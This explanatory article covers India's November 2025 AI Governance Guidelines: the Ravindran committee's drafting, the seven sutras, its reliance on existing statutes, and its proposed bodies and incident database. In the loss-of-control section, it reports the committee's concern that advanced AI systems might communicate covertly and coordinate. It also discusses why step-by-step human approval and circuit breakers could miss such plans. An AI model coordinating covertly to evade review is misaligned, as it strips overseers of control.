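# India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 and the Ravindran Committee

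## Where the guidelines came from and what the seven principles say

The India AI Governance Guidelines are a policy document on artificial intelligence that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released on 5 November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, drafted them. They contain seven guiding principles, which the committee calls sutras, and a long list of recommendations for ministries, regulators and companies. The committee advised against a separate AI law for the time being. Much of the argument about the document is over whether India's existing statutes, sector regulators and voluntary industry measures are enough without one. By December 2026 the minister responsible had said that AI's risks now call for a law.

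MeitY runs India's information technology policy and is the lead ministry for AI. The Principal Scientific Adviser advises the central government on science and technology, and Ajay Kumar Sood held the post when the guidelines came out. The IndiaAI Mission is the government's programme for building a domestic AI industry through subsidised computing power, shared datasets, training and startup funding. The cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024, according to the news site Storyboard18, and one of its strands covers "safe and trusted" AI.

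The guidelines have no legal force. An Indian ministry can impose duties on private companies only where Parliament has given it that power by statute. MeitY has such a power over online platforms under the Information Technology Act of 2000. Its IT Rules of 2021, made under that Act, require platforms to keep unlawful material off their services, and a platform that fails to do so loses its immunity for what its users post, according to MeitY's *Safeguarding Privacy and Addressing Bias in AI Applications* (2025), a written answer to Parliament. The guidelines were not issued under any comparable power. A company commits no offence merely by ignoring them, though it may be breaking another law, and a regulator that wants to enforce part of them must first write it into its own binding rules.

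### The drafting, 2023 to 2025

The work began in 2023 with an advisory group of ministry representatives and outside members, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser. According to the government portal IndiaAI, the group's task was to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". A Subcommittee on AI Governance and Guidelines Development worked under the group. Independent Directors Databank (2025), a register of company directors, dates the subcommittee to 9 November 2023.

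It is unclear who led the subcommittee. A briefing note from USISPF (2025), a US–India business forum, named Ravindran as its head. The official drafting history, in Annexure 1 of MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, names no head and lists Ravindran only as one of three people whom the subcommittee "included", with Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma. The two accounts are compatible, but the forum's note is unreliable on other points. For example, it puts the IndiaAI Mission's budget at almost $12 million, whereas RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), from a committee of the country's central bank, puts India's public investment in AI for 2024 at $1.25 billion. It is certain only that Ravindran chaired the later committee, which wrote the guidelines. Sources also differ on who created the subcommittee. Storyboard18 and the legal-news site Mondaq credit MeitY, while Annexure 1 credits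 the advisory group. The difference matters little, since MeitY published the result either way.

The subcommittee's report, released for public comment on 6 January 2025, already contained much of what appeared in the November guidelines. The subcommittee declined to define AI because it considered existing definitions either too broad or unsuited to such a fast-changing technology, though the November committee did include a definition in its glossary. The subcommittee proposed eight principles and three ways of applying them. It said regulators should consider an AI system's whole life, from development through deployment to wide diffusion. They should consider all the actors around the system together, including those who supply data and those who use the product. They should also use "techno-legal" measures, which are legal requirements built into a technical system's design so that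 the system itself enforces them. For example, the subcommittee suggested giving each actor a fixed digital identity so that investigators could trace who had done what and who was liable.

The subcommittee also went through existing law in search of gaps. It judged the law on malicious deepfakes sufficient for prosecuting offenders but saw a need for technical means of catching the material early, according to Rishikaa and Singh (2025), in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, a law-firm summary. On copyright in training data, and on bias, it left open whether current law would do. Its six proposals were:

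1. an inter-ministerial committee or governance group to coordinate AI policy;
2. a technical secretariat inside MeitY to advise that group, map the industry and assess risks;
3. a database of AI incidents, which the secretariat would run;
4. voluntary transparency commitments from industry, such as publishing fact sheets on models and testing systems by deliberate attack;
5. a study of technical tools, watermarks among them, for tracing AI-generated content;
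6. a sub-group to work on AI provisions for the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the Information Technology Act.

The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, noted in its comments on the report that the subcommittee did not want the new bodies to have statutory status at that stage. The sixth proposal was in doubt from the start because, as the Centre recalled, MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said in the same month that the ministry was in no hurry over the Digital India Act. By November the drafting committee was recommending amendments to the existing Information Technology Act.

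MeitY first gave the public three weeks to respond, until 27 January. Stakeholders asked for more time, and the ministry extended the deadline to 27 February (Nagar, 2025, *MeitY extends deadline for public comments*). On 19 March the junior minister Jitin Prasada told the lower house of Parliament that more than 100 suggestions had come in, but Annexure 1 gives a figure of more than 2,500 submissions, from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals. The first figure may count responding organisations and the second individual comments, but the annexure offers no breakdown.

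In July 2025 MeitY formed a new drafting committee to review the responses and write the final text. Sood unveiled it in November with Ravindran and Krishnan present, according to a MeitY notice. A later government explainer, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), mistakenly ties the release to the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, when the document had already been public for three months.

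### The committee and its mandate

Annexure 1 lists eleven people. Six are officials or advisers of MeitY, its IndiaAI programme or the Department of Telecommunications. Two more, Debjani Ghosh and Amlan Mohanty, are fellows of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Ghosh used to head NASSCOM, the software industry's trade association. Rahul Matthan is a partner in the law firm Trilegal. Sharad Sharma co-founded iSPIRT, a think tank for Indian software-product companies. Only Ravindran's listed affiliation is a university, and nobody on the list represents a consumer, labour or digital-rights organisation.

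The subcommittee and the new committee had the same five terms of reference. Each was to recommend a framework that promotes innovation and adoption while mitigating risks to individuals and society, justify India's approach on the basis of local conditions, and create a foundation of trust for long-term growth. Each was also to write practical guidelines that would make business easier and Indian firms more competitive, and to give sector regulators principles for their own decisions. The mandate included competitiveness but not drafting a law, so criticism of the guidelines as friendly to industry is partly criticism of the mandate.

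The committee's text has four parts. Part 1 contains the sutras. Part 2, by far the longest, covers issues and recommendations under six "pillars": infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. Part 3 is an action plan that sorts the recommendations into short, medium and long term but gives no dates for them. It places setting up the coordinating bodies in the short term, amending existing laws in the medium term, and adopting new laws for emerging risks in the long term.

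Part 4 sets out recommendations for companies and regulators. Companies should obey existing law and be able to show that they do, adopt voluntary standards, and open a channel for complaints. They should also publish reports on the risk of harm in Indian conditions, or share them confidentially with regulators if they are sensitive. Regulators should choose the least burdensome instrument that achieves their aim and avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they think them necessary.

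### The seven sutras

The MeitY committee took its seven principles, or sutras (Sanskrit for "threads"), from a Reserve Bank of India (RBI) committee on AI in finance, keeping their titles and order. The RBI, India's central bank, set up that committee on 26 December 2024 and published its Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI) on 13 August 2025, according to the press release *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (RBI, 2025). Four of the RBI committee's eight members (Ravindran, Ghosh, Matthan and Abhishek Singh of MeitY) also sat on the MeitY committee. Shortly after the RBI report came out, Matthan (2025) wrote in *Free-AI* that it differed from most AI frameworks by addressing more than risk.

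The MeitY committee rewrote the text under each title so that it would fit any sector, and some of the changes have consequences.

The first sutra, Trust is the Foundation, imposes no particular duty; the practical demands are in the other six. The RBI committee had called trust "non-negotiable" in a sector that looks after people's money. The general guidelines treat trust as a condition of adoption, on the grounds that AI will not deliver its benefits at scale if people distrust the technology, the firms that build it or the bodies that supervise it.

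People First is about human control. For banks and other lenders, the RBI committee wanted humans to have final authority and be able to override the system, and wanted citizens to know when they were dealing with AI. The guidelines say humans should have final control "as far as possible", and their version of this sutra leaves out informing people. The Ravindran Committee wants a person to be able to review or overrule AI outputs at critical decision points. Where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed algorithmic trading, it suggests circuit breakers and automated checks.

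Under Fairness and Equity, developers should design and test their systems so that outcomes do not discriminate against anyone. The MeitY committee added a reference to marginalised communities, where the RBI committee had referred to financial inclusion. Developers need representative datasets to check a system for bias in Indian conditions, and the MeitY committee recommends wider access to them.

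Accountability changed the most when the MeitY committee extended the RBI committee's principles beyond finance. The RBI committee held whoever deploys an AI system fully accountable for its decisions, however autonomous the system. The MeitY committee spreads responsibility over developers and deployers according to the function each performs, the risk of harm and the care each has taken. The approach changed because a bank is a single supervised firm with a known regulator, while an AI product elsewhere may pass through several companies before it reaches a user. But the older rule made clear exactly whom an injured customer should pursue, and the newer one needs further rules before it can do that.

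Under Understandable by Design, the RBI committee wanted the institution that deploys a system to understand its outcomes. The MeitY committee also wants explanations that users and regulators can follow, covering how the system works, what it means for the user and what the deployer intends it to do. But it asks for these only "to the extent technically feasible". Developers only partly understand how their own large models work, so this exception could exempt those models from much of the principle.

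The last sutra, Safety, Resilience and Sustainability, calls for safeguards against harm, systems that detect anomalies and give early warning, and efficient use of resources. To save resources, the committee favours smaller, "lightweight" models. In practice, the sutra means regular testing and monitoring, audit trails and procedures for reporting problems, especially in critical sectors.

### Reading "Innovation over Restraint"

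The third sutra's title is the most likely to mislead. The committee reasons that AI-led innovation serves national goals such as development and competitiveness, so governance should encourage adoption, and innovators should act responsibly and reduce potential harm. The operative sentence comes word for word from the RBI report: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

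Taken literally, this sutra is a tie-breaker. Suppose a health regulator must choose between letting hospitals use a diagnostic tool under supervision and holding it back for another year of study. If the two options look about equally good for patients, the sutra favours supervised use. If the tool misses more tumours than the doctors it would replace, other things are not equal and the sutra gives no guidance. It also applies only to "responsible" innovation, and an untested product is unlikely to qualify.

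Regulators seldom know in advance how much harm a new system will do, and the sutra leaves open whether an uncertain harm is enough to make things unequal. Elsewhere the committee leans towards going ahead. In Part 4 it asks regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" and to threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to keep compliance light. A cautious regulator could still hold a product back without contradicting the sutra, but this would go against the general direction of the document. Government publicity has followed the sutra's title. The takeaways at the top of the PIB explainer state that the guidelines prioritise innovation over restraint, omitting both the condition and the word "responsible", though the full sentence appears further down.

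### "Do no harm" and the January principles

Some summaries of the guidelines list "do no harm" as a sutra. It is not one of the seven. The phrase comes from the January 2025 report, where it formed half of the sixth principle, and the November committee did not carry it over. Set side by side, the two lists match in most places:

| January 2025 principle | Nearest sutra in the guidelines |
|---|---|
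| Transparency | Understandable by Design |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| Safety, reliability and robustness | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
| Privacy and security | Security falls under Safety, Resilience and Sustainability; privacy has no sutra |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and Equity |
| Human-centred values and "do no harm" | People First, without the phrase |
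| Inclusive and sustainable innovation | Parts of Innovation over Restraint, Fairness and Equity, and the safety sutra |
| Digital by design governance | No sutra; returns in Part 2 as the techno-legal approach |

Trust is now a separate principle and privacy no longer is, although the committee discusses data protection at length in Part 2.

The larger change was from putting harm reduction first to putting the benefits of AI first. Sridhar (2025), a legal academic in Chennai, observed in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* that the subcommittee had repeatedly made minimising harm the "core focus" of regulation. He thought this closer to the European Union's AI Act than to the British approach of putting innovation first. Ten months later, the committee wrote that the primary goal "at this stage" was to use AI for growth, inclusion, resilience and competitiveness, with risk mitigation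 as a "key pillar" of the framework. The policy instruments changed much less. In January, the subcommittee had already favoured voluntary commitments alongside rules for particular sectors, and Independent Directors Databank noted that it wanted regulation only where the risk of harm was real and specific.

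## The committee's case for relying on existing law

The committee wants regulators to govern the applications of AI in their own sectors, and not the underlying technology, because the harm a model might do depends on how it is used. The same language model can draft a loan refusal, summarise a medical file or write a school essay. The RBI already knows what an unfair loan refusal looks like, while a new AI regulator would have to learn to recognise harm in every industry.

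Many of these harms are already unlawful. An annexure to MeitY's published guidelines matches seven kinds of harm with the statutes that apply to them. A company that exaggerates what its AI product can do may breach the Consumer Protection Act of 2019. The Securities and Exchange Board of India Act of 1992 covers the use of trading algorithms to rig share prices. Some rules apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, since 2022 India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has required organisations to report cybersecurity incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours and to keep their logs for 180 days.

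The committee's other reason is that heavy regulation could slow the adoption of AI in a country that needs it. Telecoms, media, pharmaceutical and manufacturing firms are adopting AI quickly, but agriculture, education, healthcare and public services lag behind, as do rural areas. The committee expects large gains there from tools that work by voice and in many Indian languages. Licences and mandatory approvals would probably be hardest for the organisations with the least money for compliance. The committee also expects voluntary measures to produce evidence about what works, which can then inform later rules. It doesn't estimate how much a law would slow adoption, so this part of its case is more a judgement about priorities than a finding.

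The committee therefore concludes that India does not need a separate law "at this stage", "given the current assessment of risks". The conclusion depends on both qualifications. The committee expects that AI agents, which act with little supervision, may require rethinking current approaches, and its action plan lists new laws for emerging risks among the long-term steps. It also admits that India lacks empirical data on the harm AI does there, which is why it wants a national incident database. The current assessment therefore rests on limited evidence. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still support a law once the assessment changes, as the responsible minister did in 2026.

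### Deepfakes and prenatal scans

The committee gives impersonation by deepfake as an example of a harm that existing law already covers. A fraudster might clone a company director's face and voice to talk an accountant into transferring money. Section 66D of the Information Technology Act (IT Act) punishes cheating by personation using a computer. India's criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita of 2023, also punishes personation, forgery and defamation. None of these offences depends on how the fraudster made the video, so prosecutors don't need a new offence for deepfakes.

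Prosecution comes after the damage, though, and someone must first recognise the deepfake and trace it. If that fails, a victim in India may have nobody to bring a case against, even though the law covers the offence. The committee is much less confident about detection and tracing. It calls harmful deepfakes "a growing menace" and wants an expert committee to develop standards for authenticating content. It also wants a review of the regulatory framework that could lead to "additional legal measures". It accepts that malicious users can get around watermarks and that tracing tools can threaten privacy.

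The second example is a law that the committee wants reviewed, the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act. Parliament passed it in 1994 to stop parents from aborting female foetuses, and it bars medical staff from revealing a foetus's sex. AI models that analyse radiology images could be misused to find out the sex. The committee does not identify the provision that falls short. The most likely weakness is enforcement, because officials police the ban largely by registering clinics and ultrasound machines and inspecting their records, while software could read a saved scan elsewhere. If so, the remedy is a narrow amendment by people who know the health sector, and a general AI statute would not obviously work better.

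### The gaps the committee admits

The committee calls for an urgent and comprehensive review of relevant laws and discusses several unresolved areas, three of which directly affect how companies build and sell AI.

The IT Act defines an "intermediary" as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record for somebody else, or provides a service relating to that record. The definition is broad enough to include search engines and cyber cafés. Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for other people's unlawful content if they do not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it or modify it.

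The immunity fits chatbots badly because the user supplies a question and the system writes the answer. The committee thinks the immunity would not apply to many systems that generate or modify content. If that is right, a chatbot's provider could face a defamation claim over an answer, even though a social media platform could safely host the same answer if a user posted it. The claimant would still have to prove defamation under ordinary law. The committee wants Parliament to amend the Act to define developers, deployers and users and set out what each must do.

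A year later, businesses were still working with the old statute. India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026), a compliance guide dated 6 November 2026, explains how the IT Act of 2000 and the data protection law of 2023 apply to companies that use AI. Any broader change may have to wait for a MeitY consultation paper. On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised the paper within a month. It was still delayed on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

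**Data protection and training.** The committee relies on the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act, one of the main statutes in its case, to deal with companies that train models on personal data without consent. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, but it was not yet in force when the committee wrote because the government had not finalised the rules, so nobody had tested it on an AI company. MeitY notified the rules in mid-November 2025, days after releasing the guidelines. Under the timetable set then, most of the duties on companies would be enforceable only from May 2027.

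The rules also left some substantive questions unsettled. Under purpose limitation, a company may use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The committee asked whether this principle is compatible with modern AI, and how far the exemptions for publicly available data and for research extend to training. It left these questions to the AI Governance Group, the coordinating body it proposed, and said that some of the answers might need legislation.

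Training a model usually involves copying large numbers of books, articles and images. Section 52 of the Copyright Act of 1957 allows "fair dealing" for private or personal use, including research. The committee read this as limited to non-commercial use and doubted that it covered much modern AI training. It favoured an exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works in bulk for computer analysis without asking permission, combined with protection for copyright holders. But the decision belonged to a separate eight-member committee that the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) had set up in April 2025.

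The DPIIT committee, by contrast, found text and data mining exceptions unsuitable, with or without a right for owners to opt out, in its first working paper, released on 8 December 2025, according to AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface*. It also rejected voluntary and extended collective licensing, and proposed a mandatory blanket licence instead. Under this licence, developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access, and would pay royalties set under the statute. One option was for a new committee to link the rates to an AI company's global revenue, according to CADE's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy*.

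The DPIIT committee took comments on its first paper until 6 February 2026. Its second paper, on whether anyone can hold copyright in AI-generated work, was due at about the same time. In October the committee had gone quiet and still had not prepared the second paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court considered whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training its models on ANI's articles, and on 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to order an interim halt. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call this the first Indian decision to consider the question. The judge held that, on a first view of the facts, OpenAI's training fell within Section 52. He said that requiring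 licences from many sources would make language models "economically unviable" and that an injunction would hurt models under development in India. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, points out that the ruling leaves open whether other developers might need licences.

The ruling supports the committee's general case, since a judge applied a 1957 statute to a language model without new legislation. But it conflicts with the committee's doubts about Section 52 and with the DPIIT committee's plan to make developers pay. Because the ruling was interim and the DPIIT proposal had not been adopted, publishers and developers still had no settled rule in late 2026.

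### Voluntary commitments

The committee relies first on voluntary measures rather than a statute. These include codes of practice, technical standards, public commitments and audits, and the committee wants them to be proportionate to risk. A low-risk product might need only a transparency report and a complaints channel, while a tool for health or finance would need additional safeguards.

To encourage companies to adopt voluntary safeguards, the committee proposes four incentives. Companies that adopt them could test products in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some legal immunity, and could receive certificates or ratings, technical help with compliance, and a better chance of venture capital. Pressure would come from published test results, questioning by parliamentary committees, and competitors and civil society groups that report violations. The committee suggests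 that MeitY might publish a schedule for compliance over the following 9 to 12 months, and that sector regulators could later make some of the voluntary measures mandatory.

The incentives suit Indian startups best. A young company may badly want investors, toolkits and a government certificate. A large foreign developer with hundreds of millions of users needs none of them, though it may care about its reputation with Indian officials. The prospect that voluntary commitments will become compulsory is probably what would persuade such a company most.

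### DEPA for AI Training

The committee also wants techno-legal measures, and its main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). The original version lets people in India share their financial records, for example with a lender, through an intermediary that manages their consent. DEPA for AI Training adapts the idea to large, de-identified datasets, where asking each person for consent would be impractical.

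Its developers at iSPIRT explain the process with an imagined case in iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training*. Three drug companies are working on the same rare disease. Each has trial data on a few hundred patients, too few to train a good model of who responds to treatment, and none wants to show its data to the others. The process would run as follows:

1. An intermediary registers the companies and has them sign an electronic contract. The contract sets out in machine-readable form what each contributes, what the others may do with it and which privacy rules apply.
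2. Each company encrypts its data and uploads them to a "confidential clean room", an isolated computing environment that can prove cryptographically that nobody has tampered with it. The clean room decrypts the data only after checking the security and compliance conditions.
3. Software inside the clean room combines the datasets and trains the model, using a technique called differential privacy to limit what the model can reveal about any one patient.
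4. The trained model and its logs leave the clean room, but the data do not. Only the companies that the contract authorises can decrypt the model, and auditors can inspect the logs.

Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise during training. It guarantees that one person's records can make any given result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance written δ. With ε at 0.1, the increase is at most about 10.5%. Each round of training uses up part of a fixed "privacy budget", and training must stop when the budget runs out. A smaller ε protects patients more but requires more noise, which can make the model less accurate.

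The committee acknowledges this loss of performance and notes that DEPA has little influence on what happens after training. A credit model could protect every borrower's privacy and still turn people down unfairly. The committee therefore wants DEPA combined with bias audits, transparency frameworks and "sector-specific regulations" for high-risk uses, so its approach would still require some further rules.

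The drug example also raises a legal problem that software cannot solve. The patients agreed to share their data only with the company that ran their own trial, and many of them can no longer be contacted. DEPA would limit the risk of identifying them, but lawmakers or courts would still have to decide whether that protection can legally replace consent. Until they do, there is no settled rule for a contract in code to enforce. The unresolved questions about purpose limitation and research apply here too.

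DEPA for AI Training was still at an early stage in late 2026. MeitY's S. Krishnan unveiled a handbook for it in Bengaluru on 30 October. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) describes it as a draft framework with four technical parts: a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, a secure data environment and differential privacy. According to the handbook, removing names and ID numbers is not enough, because others can still re-identify people. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that pilots are planned in finance and healthcare. The undated code page for the sample software, iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training*, warns against using it in production.

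iSPIRT helped MeitY prepare the handbook, and its co-founder Sharad Sharma sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines. The committee's leading example of a techno-legal measure is thus a project of one member's own organisation. That is a reason to want independent results from the pilots, although the committee was open about the design's limits.

### Graded liability

When something goes wrong, the committee would grade each party's liability in line with its accountability sutra, which is close to how courts already think about negligence. Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool that a startup has built on a larger company's model, and the tool sends a seriously ill patient home. The startup would carry less of the blame if it had tested the tool on Indian patients and warned of a known weakness, and the hospital would carry more if it had ignored that warning.

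The hard case is a patient who is harmed even though everyone took reasonable care. The committee recognises that AI systems are probabilistic and will sometimes cause such harm. It cites the RBI committee's call for a "tolerant" attitude to first-time, one-off errors in finance, but insists that the rule of law comes first. It does not settle who should compensate the patient, or who must prove what. The action plan lists "clear liability regimes" among the short-term tasks.

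The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, tried to fill part of the gap on 30 October 2026 by releasing a guide to liability for AI agents. The guide proposes no new standards. It applies established legal doctrines to systems that combine several vendors' products and maps where responsibility lies along the chain, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide for Agentic AI* (2026). This gives some support to the view that existing law can cover new technology. But the guide does not bind courts, and companies would have less use for it if the committee's clear liability regimes were in place.

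### Binding duties and the defence in Parliament

The committee is less attached to voluntary measures than summaries of its work suggest. Its recommendations would "require human oversight" to guard against loss of control, especially in sensitive sectors with critical infrastructure. They would also "impose obligations" on developers, deployers and users in proportion to their function and the risk, such as content removal and transparency reporting, and "mandate grievance redressal mechanisms", though elsewhere the committee only recommends that organisations set them up. Parliament, a ministry or a sector regulator would have to make these duties binding. The committee's objection is to a single "horizontal" law covering AI in every sector, which leaves plenty of room for binding rules within sectors.

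The government defended the same position that winter. On 16 December 2025 Krishnan told an industry meeting that the government would avoid new AI laws unless they were "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). Three days later the junior minister Jitin Prasada told the upper house of Parliament that the guidelines relied on the IT Act, the DPDP Act and sector rules, according to the official release, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). He said that sector regulators would remain responsible for enforcement within their legal mandates. The guidelines created no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies under statute. Prasada also said the approach included government-funded research on deepfake detection, privacy and cybersecurity.

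The claim in the release's title is hard to reconcile with the rest of the statement. The guidelines have no legal force, so any ban on deploying a system would have to come from a statute or a regulator's rule. The claim therefore holds in banking if the RBI uses its powers, but is much weaker in an industry without its own regulator. The guidelines also don't list high-risk systems. The committee had only recommended that India develop a way to classify risks, so a company could not tell from the guidelines whether its product was one that Prasada had in mind.

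## The proposed institutions and incident database, and what has been built

The committee wanted new institutions to classify risks, among other tasks. It proposed an AI Governance Group (AIGG) to set policy and coordinate ministries, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise that group. It also wanted more resources for the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the IndiaAI Mission had recently set up. Enforcement would stay with ministries and sector regulators.

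### Who would do what

The AIGG would be a small, permanent body, and the committee suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as its chair. Its members would come from MeitY, the ministries of Home Affairs and External Affairs, the departments for telecoms and for science, and NITI Aayog. Regulators would also have seats, including the RBI, the Competition Commission, the Data Protection Board and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). The group would coordinate AI policy, study new risks and gaps in the law, and issue guidelines on how to hold companies accountable.

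The committee did not propose a statute for the AIGG. Without one, the group could not fine a company, order it to withdraw a product or demand its test results. It also could not overrule the RBI, whose powers come from Parliament. If the RBI and the Data Protection Board disagreed about an AI lending tool, the group could bring them together, but only they could change their own rules.

MeitY would appoint the expert committee, a small panel of people who know AI research, engineering, law, public administration or national security. It would brief the AIGG on new capabilities, risks and foreign policy. The AISI would test AI systems, draft standards and explain how existing laws apply to AI. It would also represent India in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Ravindran Committee did not propose giving the AISI a right to inspect companies' models, so the AISI would need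 a developer's cooperation to test anything unreleased.

Critics had raised the question of independence before the committee began work. In a joint response to the January 2025 report, *DAU RegHorizon Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), DAU and RegHorizon warned of regulatory capture, in which supervisors come to serve the interests they are supposed to supervise. They feared that AI projects run by government or Big Tech would get preferential treatment, and suggested an oversight body with members from academia, industry and civil society.

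The committee's design only partly met this. Outsiders could join the TPEC, but it would only advise, and every suggested member of the AIGG was a public body. MeitY would also both promote AI adoption and give guidance on AI regulation. Neither the committee nor the ministry appears to have replied to the criticism directly.

### Six kinds of risk, and loss of control

The committee sorted the risks of AI into six categories:

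1. malicious use, such as deepfakes or the deliberate corruption of training data;
2. bias and discrimination, such as a hiring decision based on inaccurate data;
3. transparency failures, such as developing a system with people's personal data without their consent;
4. systemic risks, such as disruption to the supply of AI because a few firms dominate the market;
5. loss of control over AI systems;
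6. threats to national security, including disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on infrastructure and autonomous weapons.

It also called for special protection for children, whose attention can be exploited by recommendation engines, and for women, who are the main victims of sexual deepfakes.

The list's categories overlap, and it does not rank them. A deepfake meant to start a riot belongs in both the first and the sixth, and a regulator could not tell from the list whether it deserves more attention than a biased hiring tool. The committee left the ranking to a future risk framework, which it wanted India to base on evidence of actual harm.

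The committee's concern about loss of control is that AI systems can change in ways that are hard to predict. It also mentions that advanced systems might develop covert communication and work together in ways that worsen security problems. Its main safeguard, as under the People First sutra, is human review at critical decision points. For example, if an AI system managing a power grid recommended cutting off a district, an engineer would have to approve it first.

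The committee suggests circuit breakers for high-speed trading, where thousands of orders can go out before anyone has read the first. The breakers would stop trading automatically when, for example, losses or order volumes pass a preset limit, so that people can investigate before restarting the system.

These safeguards are better suited to a system that makes mistakes than to several systems that coordinate covertly. A circuit breaker reacts only to the quantities its designers chose to measure. An engineer who approves one step at a time could miss a plan made up of many harmless-looking steps. The audit trails that the committee wants in critical sectors would help investigators afterwards. The committee does not explain how anyone would detect covert coordination in time, or which decisions count as critical.

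### From an incident to a policy

For its national incident database, the committee uses the OECD's definition of an incident. Under this definition, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. The committee's glossary has a broader definition that includes malfunctions "potentially causing harm". Near misses would therefore count under the glossary but not under the OECD's definition.

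An invented example shows how the database is supposed to work. A telecom operator updates its AI filter for spam calls. The filter starts blocking rural clinics because they ring many patients in quick succession, much as telemarketers do, and a patient misses a call about a dangerous test result. The problem is plausible, as Agarwal and Nene (2025) note in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* that an anti-spam system like the one the Indian operator Bharti Airtel uses could block legitimate communications.

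The patient, the clinic or the operator could report the incident. The report might go to a local database for telecoms, run by a regulator or another authorised body. Staff there would record it in a standard schema, a fixed set of fields for facts such as the type of system, the cause and the severity of the harm. The national database would then query the local ones, using the schema they all share. A search for filters that blocked legitimate messages might find a similar problem at a bank.

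The AISI could then test several filters and might find that their developers had trained them on very few calls from clinics. With that evidence, the AIGG could issue guidance, and TRAI could require operators to test each update against a list of public-service numbers. Later reports would show whether the rule had worked.

The operator could report confidentially and "without the threat of penalties". The patient would have to seek a remedy elsewhere, because the committee wants companies to keep complaints channels separate from the database. The committee also wants the national system to hold classified intelligence on AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks, which would need much tighter access controls than a record of blocked calls.

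The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a standards body under the telecom department, had drafted a schema for reporting AI incidents by June 2025, before the guidelines came out. Grover (2025) reported in *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* that it would cover system failures, unexpected results and the harmful effects of automated decisions. Companies, developers and public institutions in sectors such as telecoms and power would submit the reports, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*.

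Two research papers give reasons for a common format. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) reviewed the existing open databases and found no standard way of gathering incident data. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes fields for severity, causes and types of harm. A severity field would distinguish serious incidents, such as the missed test result, from minor ones, such as a badly targeted advertisement.

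India has also taken the idea to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms. According to the ITU's summary, the proposal is a machine-readable schema that would let computers exchange records of incidents in cable networks. An ITU document listing (2026) shows that it was still a draft in June 2026, when India's telecom department submitted revisions.

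### Voluntary or mandatory reporting

The operator probably has no duty to report the spam filter's failure to anyone, because no attack caused it. If hackers had tampered with the filter, the operator would have had six hours to tell CERT-In. Agarwal and Nene examined the Telecommunications Act of 2023, CERT-In's rules and the data protection law. They found that all three concentrate on cybersecurity and data breaches and do not cover failures such as bias or declining performance.

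Their main technical example concerns 5G masts, which use AI to direct radio beams towards users. If engineers train the model mostly on users along one diagonal path across a square test area, and then check it with data from the same path, it can pass every test but give people elsewhere in the square a worse signal. This involves no break-in or data leak, so there is nothing to report to CERT-In. A six-hour deadline would also suit this kind of fault badly, because the fault might take months to notice.

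The case for voluntary reporting is that companies hide their failures when disclosing them leads to fines. A promise of no penalties could bring in reports from small firms that can't afford lawyers, and reports of near misses that inspectors wouldn't find. The government could also start collecting reports without waiting for Parliament.

Companies also have reasons other than fines to stay silent. Agarwal and Nene observe that telecom operators are reluctant to disclose AI failures because of commercial sensitivity and the risk to their reputation. Confidentiality reduces that risk without removing it. They add that existing AI incident databases, which have no regulatory mandate, miss many incidents. Patchy reporting could also mislead policymakers by making the most honest companies look the most dangerous. This is a particular problem for the committee because it wants evidence of harm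 to guide decisions about regulation, and officials could take a lack of reports as evidence that AI is safe.

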